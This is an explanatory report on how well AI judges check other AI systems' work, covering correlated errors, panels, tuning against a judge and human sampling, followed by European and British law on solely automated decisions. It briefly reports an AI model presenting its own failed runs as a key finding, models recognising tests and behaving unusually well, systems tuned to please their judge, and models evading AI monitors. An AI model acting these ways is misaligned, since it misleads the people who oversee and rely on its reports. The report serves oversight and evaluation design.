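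The remedy depends on the cause. An equally capable model from another developer might fix favouritism, but if neither model understands the parking rule, the office needs a better judge or a person. Waiting for more capable models may not be enough to fix favouritism. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

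A judge can also let a mistake through without favouring anyone, by making the same mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A similar model acting as judge might have misread the failures in the same way and approved the report.

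### How much models' mistakes overlap

Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. (Unlike the 60% in the example above, this figure counts only questions that both models got wrong.) In a second set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random.

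Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured each model's similarity to the judge by how much their mistakes overlapped on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Models more similar to a judge tended to receive higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy explained some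 of this, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A company that relied on this judge's ratings to choose between the two would have picked the worse one.

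Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this pattern continues, AI judges may become less useful as independent checks even as they become more accurate. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions are a limited guide to how models check letters or code.

#### What a panel is worth

A company might try to solve the problem by asking several judges to vote. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

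effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

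All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so an office that treated their agreement as near certainty would be wrong in one of every 11 such cases. People share mistakes too. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators are between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions, though the comparison favours people because other people's votes determined which answers counted as right.

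Two later studies had similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones would. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and instructions provided about as much as 2.6 independent ones.

The studies differ on whether a panel does better than its best single judge. In Kohli's study, the best judge did as well as the panel or better, while the *SynthAVE* panel beat all its members. A panel may still make sense for an office that doesn't know which judge is best, but the office shouldn't count the votes as separate pieces of evidence.

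### When a system learns to satisfy its judge

A judge's accuracy can also fall without any change to the judge. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 draft letters are bad. Ninety have the wrong address, which the judge always detects, and the other ten misstate a rule in confident language, which it never detects, so the judge catches 90% of bad drafts.

The developer now adjusts the drafting system until the judge stops rejecting letters. The wrong addresses disappear, but the ten misstated rules remain. The system has improved, from 10% bad letters to 1%. But the judge now catches none of the bad letters, and an office that relied on the judge's old 90% catch rate would think almost no bad letters were left.

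The result can be worse if the adjustments reward whatever the judge likes. If confident language wins approval, the system may produce more of it, and the ten misstated rules may become 30. The system may also win approval by writing longer answers, which would not make it any safer. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. They also cite an experiment in which long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

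Choosing among finished versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions that all get 92% of letters right, and the judge's quirks typically move each version's score up or down by two points. The version with the highest score will appear to get about 96% right. Testing it on more letters with the same judge won't correct the overestimate, because its quirks will be the same.

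A company should measure its AI judge's accuracy again after every round of training or selection, by comparing the judge's verdicts on the new system's output with people's. Doctronic, for example, has talked about tuning its system to approve more renewals. If it used its AI judge to guide that tuning, the judge's earlier accuracy would no longer be evidence of how well it checks the tuned system.

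#### Passing a test it recognises

A test can only predict a system's ordinary behaviour if the system behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Some recent models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Suppose a system passes 300 test cases without an error, which would normally put the upper limit on its error rate at about 1%. If it recognised 200 of those cases and behaved unusually well on them, only the other 100 are good evidence, and the limit rises to about 3%. In practice nobody knows how many cases the system recognised, so nobody can calculate the right limit.

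A failed test is still informative, because a system that fails when it recognises a test is unlikely to do better in use. Offices can reduce the risk of a system recognising a test by judging real letters from the ordinary queue instead of specially written ones. Developers have also found that some models can evade AI monitors, so an AI judge's record with one system is weak evidence of how well it will assess another.

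### What an AI judge does better than people

Despite these faults, an AI judge can read every letter. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 letters are wrong. A clerk who reads a random 5% and never makes a mistake will find about ten of the wrong letters, while a judge that reads them all and catches only 40% of the wrong ones will find 80. If the judge also holds back 1% of the good letters, a clerk has to check only 178 letters.

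The judge also doesn't get tired, so the office can run it overnight, and can rerun it on old letters when a rule changes. It can apply one written standard to every applicant, while two clerks might interpret that standard differently. It costs so much less per letter that the office can afford to check work nobody would otherwise read.

A catch rate of 40% may also be no worse than human review. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved only 39% of the hidden defects. If an office's clerks are rushed and do no better than that, an AI judge may be a fair replacement for them, and the two together may catch more than either alone.

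These are good reasons to add a judge, but they support removing human reviewers only if someone knows how many mistakes the judge misses, and that number can't come from the judge itself.

### Testing the remedies

#### Judges from different developers

Choosing a judge from another developer helps, but only partly. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two checkers each miss a share *m* of faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

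both miss = *m*² + ρ · *m* · (1 − *m*)

| Two checkers that each miss 10% | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same family | 0.53 | 5.8% |

Switching to a different model family therefore closes about a third of the gap between the same-family result and full independence. The correlations come from a product-labelling task and could be higher or lower for the office's permit letters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

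Giving the judge different information may help more than changing the model. If the drafting system misreads a flat number as a house number on a scanned form, a second model reading the same scan may misread it too. A simple program that looks up the applicant's address in the city's records won't make that mistake, although the records may be out of date.

#### Planted errors

An office can test an AI judge by planting known errors in its queue, as it can with a clerk. This quickly reveals whether the judge approves everything, and shows which kinds of error it misses. But people tend to plant errors that are easy to think of, such as swapped digits. A judge might catch 90% of those but only 40% of the drafting system's own mistakes, which it is most likely to share.

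It is better to plant real mistakes that the system made and people found, although these still leave out mistakes nobody noticed. The office should also keep the planted errors from the developer and replace them regularly, because tuning the system or the judge on them will raise the score without necessarily improving anything else.

#### Continuing human samples

Only a check from outside the two models can reveal mistakes that both make, and for most letters that means human review. The reviewer should read a random sample of the letters the judge approved, as well as the ones it held.

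In the example, the judge approves 9,822 letters, of which 120 are wrong. A clerk who reads 500 of them should find about six errors. From that result, the office could conclude that between 0.4% and 2.6% of the approved letters are wrong, or about 40 to 260 letters. The range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the judge caught nearly every error. Repeating the sample every month would narrow the range, as long as neither system changed.

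The clerk has to be good at finding errors, because one who catches only three of six would lead the office to think the system is twice as safe as it is. Reading 500 letters carefully, with all the records available, is more realistic than reading 10,000, so the office should be able to give the sample to its best people.

### Who may accept an AI judge's evidence

The company that built or runs a system benefits if it passes, and can usually choose the judge, the instructions and the version it submits. As with the contractors in the factory rules, the company could submit an AI judge's results, but someone else should decide whether they are good enough. That person should ask how many of this system's real mistakes the judge missed, and who counted them.

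Outside auditors could do some of this work. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date, so an auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to work before then.

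Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the agreement behind these dates "nonbinding". The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the announced commitments don't specify what evidence auditors must see or whether they can stop a release.

Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. It is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

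An auditor can be financially independent and still depend on the company's evidence. If it reruns the company's AI judge on the company's test cases, it will reproduce the company's results, including the mistakes. To learn more, it needs to choose its own cases from real use, include outputs the judge approved, and have people read some of them.

Even a careful audit of a developer would not settle whether the permit office can do without its clerks. The auditor would examine a general model, but the office uses that model with its own instructions, forms and parking rules. City officials would still have to test the model in that setup and decide how many wrong letters they are willing to send.

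## European and British law on solely automated decisions

Even if city officials are satisfied with the permit system's error rate, removing the clerks may be illegal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to leave an important decision about a person entirely to a machine, however accurate the machine is. Britain had the same rule until February 2026, when a looser one replaced it.

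### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice called the rule a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

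There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation therefore can't approve removing human review by itself, however good its evidence. It needs permission from a legislature or from the person concerned, or it must be able to convince a regulator or court that the decision is necessary for a contract. A permit office would probably need a law that permits this, because it has no ordinary contract with residents, and their consent means little when they can't get a permit anywhere else.

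Under all three exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 gives these rights explicitly for contracts and consent, and the CJEU held that any law authorising automated decisions must provide them too. The organisation must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". The exceptions let an organisation drop review before a decision is made, but it must still have someone available to review the decision on request.

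### When a credit score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

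In December 2023 the court rejected this argument, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If the court had accepted the argument, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had made no "decision", and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates a score.

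SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Court of Justice left the German court to check whether German law provided one. The German court had serious doubts, because the law in question regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies calculate them.

The judgment also makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human step. If an employee must confirm each refusal but nearly always follows the score, the score still determines the outcome. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the rule doesn't apply if someone at the bank makes the decision after actually deliberating.

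The two may be hard to tell apart, because a low override rate is as ambiguous for loan officers as for permit clerks, and the court gave no percentage that would settle the matter. A bank could defend itself better if it could show what else its officers looked at and why they sometimes departed from the score.

#### A proposal to loosen the rule

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new text would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the change would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, whereas the current article prohibits them with exceptions.

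The change to the contract exception would probably matter more in practice. An applicant can now argue that automation isn't necessary for a loan, since bank employees decided on loans long before computers did. The proposal would remove that argument. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

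### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

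None of this generally requires a person to take part in each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. Otherwise, the oversight must suit the risks and the setting, so one person may be able to oversee thousands of decisions, as with Vara's monitoring of breast screening sites.

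A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22. An officer who watches the refusal rate and can switch the system off is overseeing it, but hasn't considered any individual applicant's case.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for credit, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to have technical standards ready before companies must comply.

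### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations can now make most automated decisions without relying on any of the three exceptions.

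The British version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) still has two restrictions on solely automated decisions. The first covers sensitive information, such as a person's health, ethnic origin or religion. Software may decide alone using such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. The second stops organisations from justifying automated decisions with a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of purposes that the law approves in advance.

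A British permit office could therefore let software decide on ordinary permits. But an application for a disabled bay would normally contain health data, so the office would have to meet the stricter conditions or keep a clerk for those cases. Keeping a clerk is sensible because wrongly refusing a disabled bay does more harm than wrongly refusing an ordinary permit.

When software alone makes a significant decision, the organisation must tell people about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can add to these safeguards. They can also specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so the test could become stricter or weaker without a new Act.

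#### What counts as meaningful review

British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, interprets the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, a reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand how the system works and where it fails, and have the authority to change the result. The review has to happen for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. Spot checks don't count either, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

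On this reading, the permit office's decisions become solely automated at the first stage of withdrawing its clerk. At that stage, letters go out immediately, though the clerk still reads every one the next morning. Utah's draft law on medical AI draws the legal line at the same point.

The criteria describe a reviewer's powers and preparation but set no minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A trained clerk with full authority could meet them and still miss most mistakes, as many reviewers in experiments do. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, goes further by expecting organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and log every override with the reasons. It also suggests mystery shopping, in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

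The toolkit suggests reinstating manual review if automated decisions fall below an acceptable level. But this is only an "option to consider", and each organisation sets its own level.

The guidance on automated decisions isn't final either. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. The ICO (2026) also acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

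### One loan application under both laws

Suppose Maria applies online for a loan. A credit agency gives her a low score because its records wrongly show an unpaid phone bill, and the bank's software refuses her within seconds.

In the EU, the bank needs an exception to use the software this way. It would probably argue that the automated decision is necessary for the loan contract, and a regulator might reply that an employee could have made the decision. Because the bank relies heavily on the score, the agency needs an exception too. The agency has no contract with Maria, so it would have to find a law that authorises its scoring or get her explicit consent.

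If both have an exception, Maria can ask a person at the bank to reconsider. She can also ask the agency how it arrived at the score, which is more useful here because the mistake is in the agency's records. An employee who saw only the score could have confirmed the refusal in good faith without learning about the phone bill.

In Britain, the bank can use the software without needing an exception, provided that it uses no sensitive data and doesn't rely on a recognised legitimate interest. It must explain this particular refusal to Maria. For a loan, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) suggests covering the data used, the period it came from and the risk factors the system identified. The bank should also mention any data from another company that influenced the result. If it does this well, Maria learns about the phone bill and can send her receipt. The bank must act on her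 request within a month, or three months if the case is complex, and the reviewer must consider her new evidence.

The SCHUFA judgment came after Britain left the EU and doesn't bind British courts, so it's less certain that the agency's score would count as a decision in Britain. Under either law, Maria can still ask the agency to correct its records.

From December 2027, the European bank will also need trained people to oversee its credit system. They might notice a sudden rise in refusals caused by one agency's faulty records, a pattern no single applicant could see.

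### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some arguments for human review don't depend on whether people make fewer mistakes. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and describes the article as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". A score like SCHUFA's predicts that Maria will behave as people with similar characteristics have behaved. The dignity argument is that somebody should consider her own circumstances even if the prediction is usually right. But loan officers generalise about people too, and a decision by an officer who spends 20 seconds on her file is hardly more respectful than an automated one.

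Another argument for human review is that people deserve an explanation, but that may be a reason to demand better software rather than a human decision. A human reviewer can't explain a score if the agency keeps the factors behind it secret. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that explainable AI is essential for meeting Article 22's transparency requirements.

The strongest of these arguments is that people need to be able to contest decisions. Even an accurate system will be wrong about somebody, and that person needs to be able to present new facts to someone who can change the result. An objection form isn't enough, since Australia's welfare agency let people respond and still charged many of them false debts. But this argument supports human review on request more than a human decision in every case.

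The main objection to a general right is that it can protect slow or biased human decisions. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay their loans apply to a bank. Its officers would refuse 500 of them, while its software would refuse 200. Requiring an officer to decide every case would deny loans to 300 more people and make everyone wait longer. If the officers also disliked applicants from certain districts, this requirement would leave that prejudice in place. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that software can reproduce such bias or make it worse, but also notes that organisations can audit and improve the criteria that software applies.

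Review on request avoids most of this harm, but it helps only those who ask. If a fifth of the 200 people the software wrongly refused ask for a review, and reviewers correct three quarters of those refusals, 30 people get their loans and 170 don't. That is far fewer than 500 wrong refusals, but 160 of the 170 never asked for a review. The ICO points out that people in precarious finances or with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision, so they may be overrepresented among those 160.

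The ICO advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions that people have challenged. That figure does not cover the 160 who did not challenge theirs. The bank could estimate their number by having officers re-examine a random sample of refusals. These spot checks would not count as meaningful human involvement or as the human intervention that applicants can demand.
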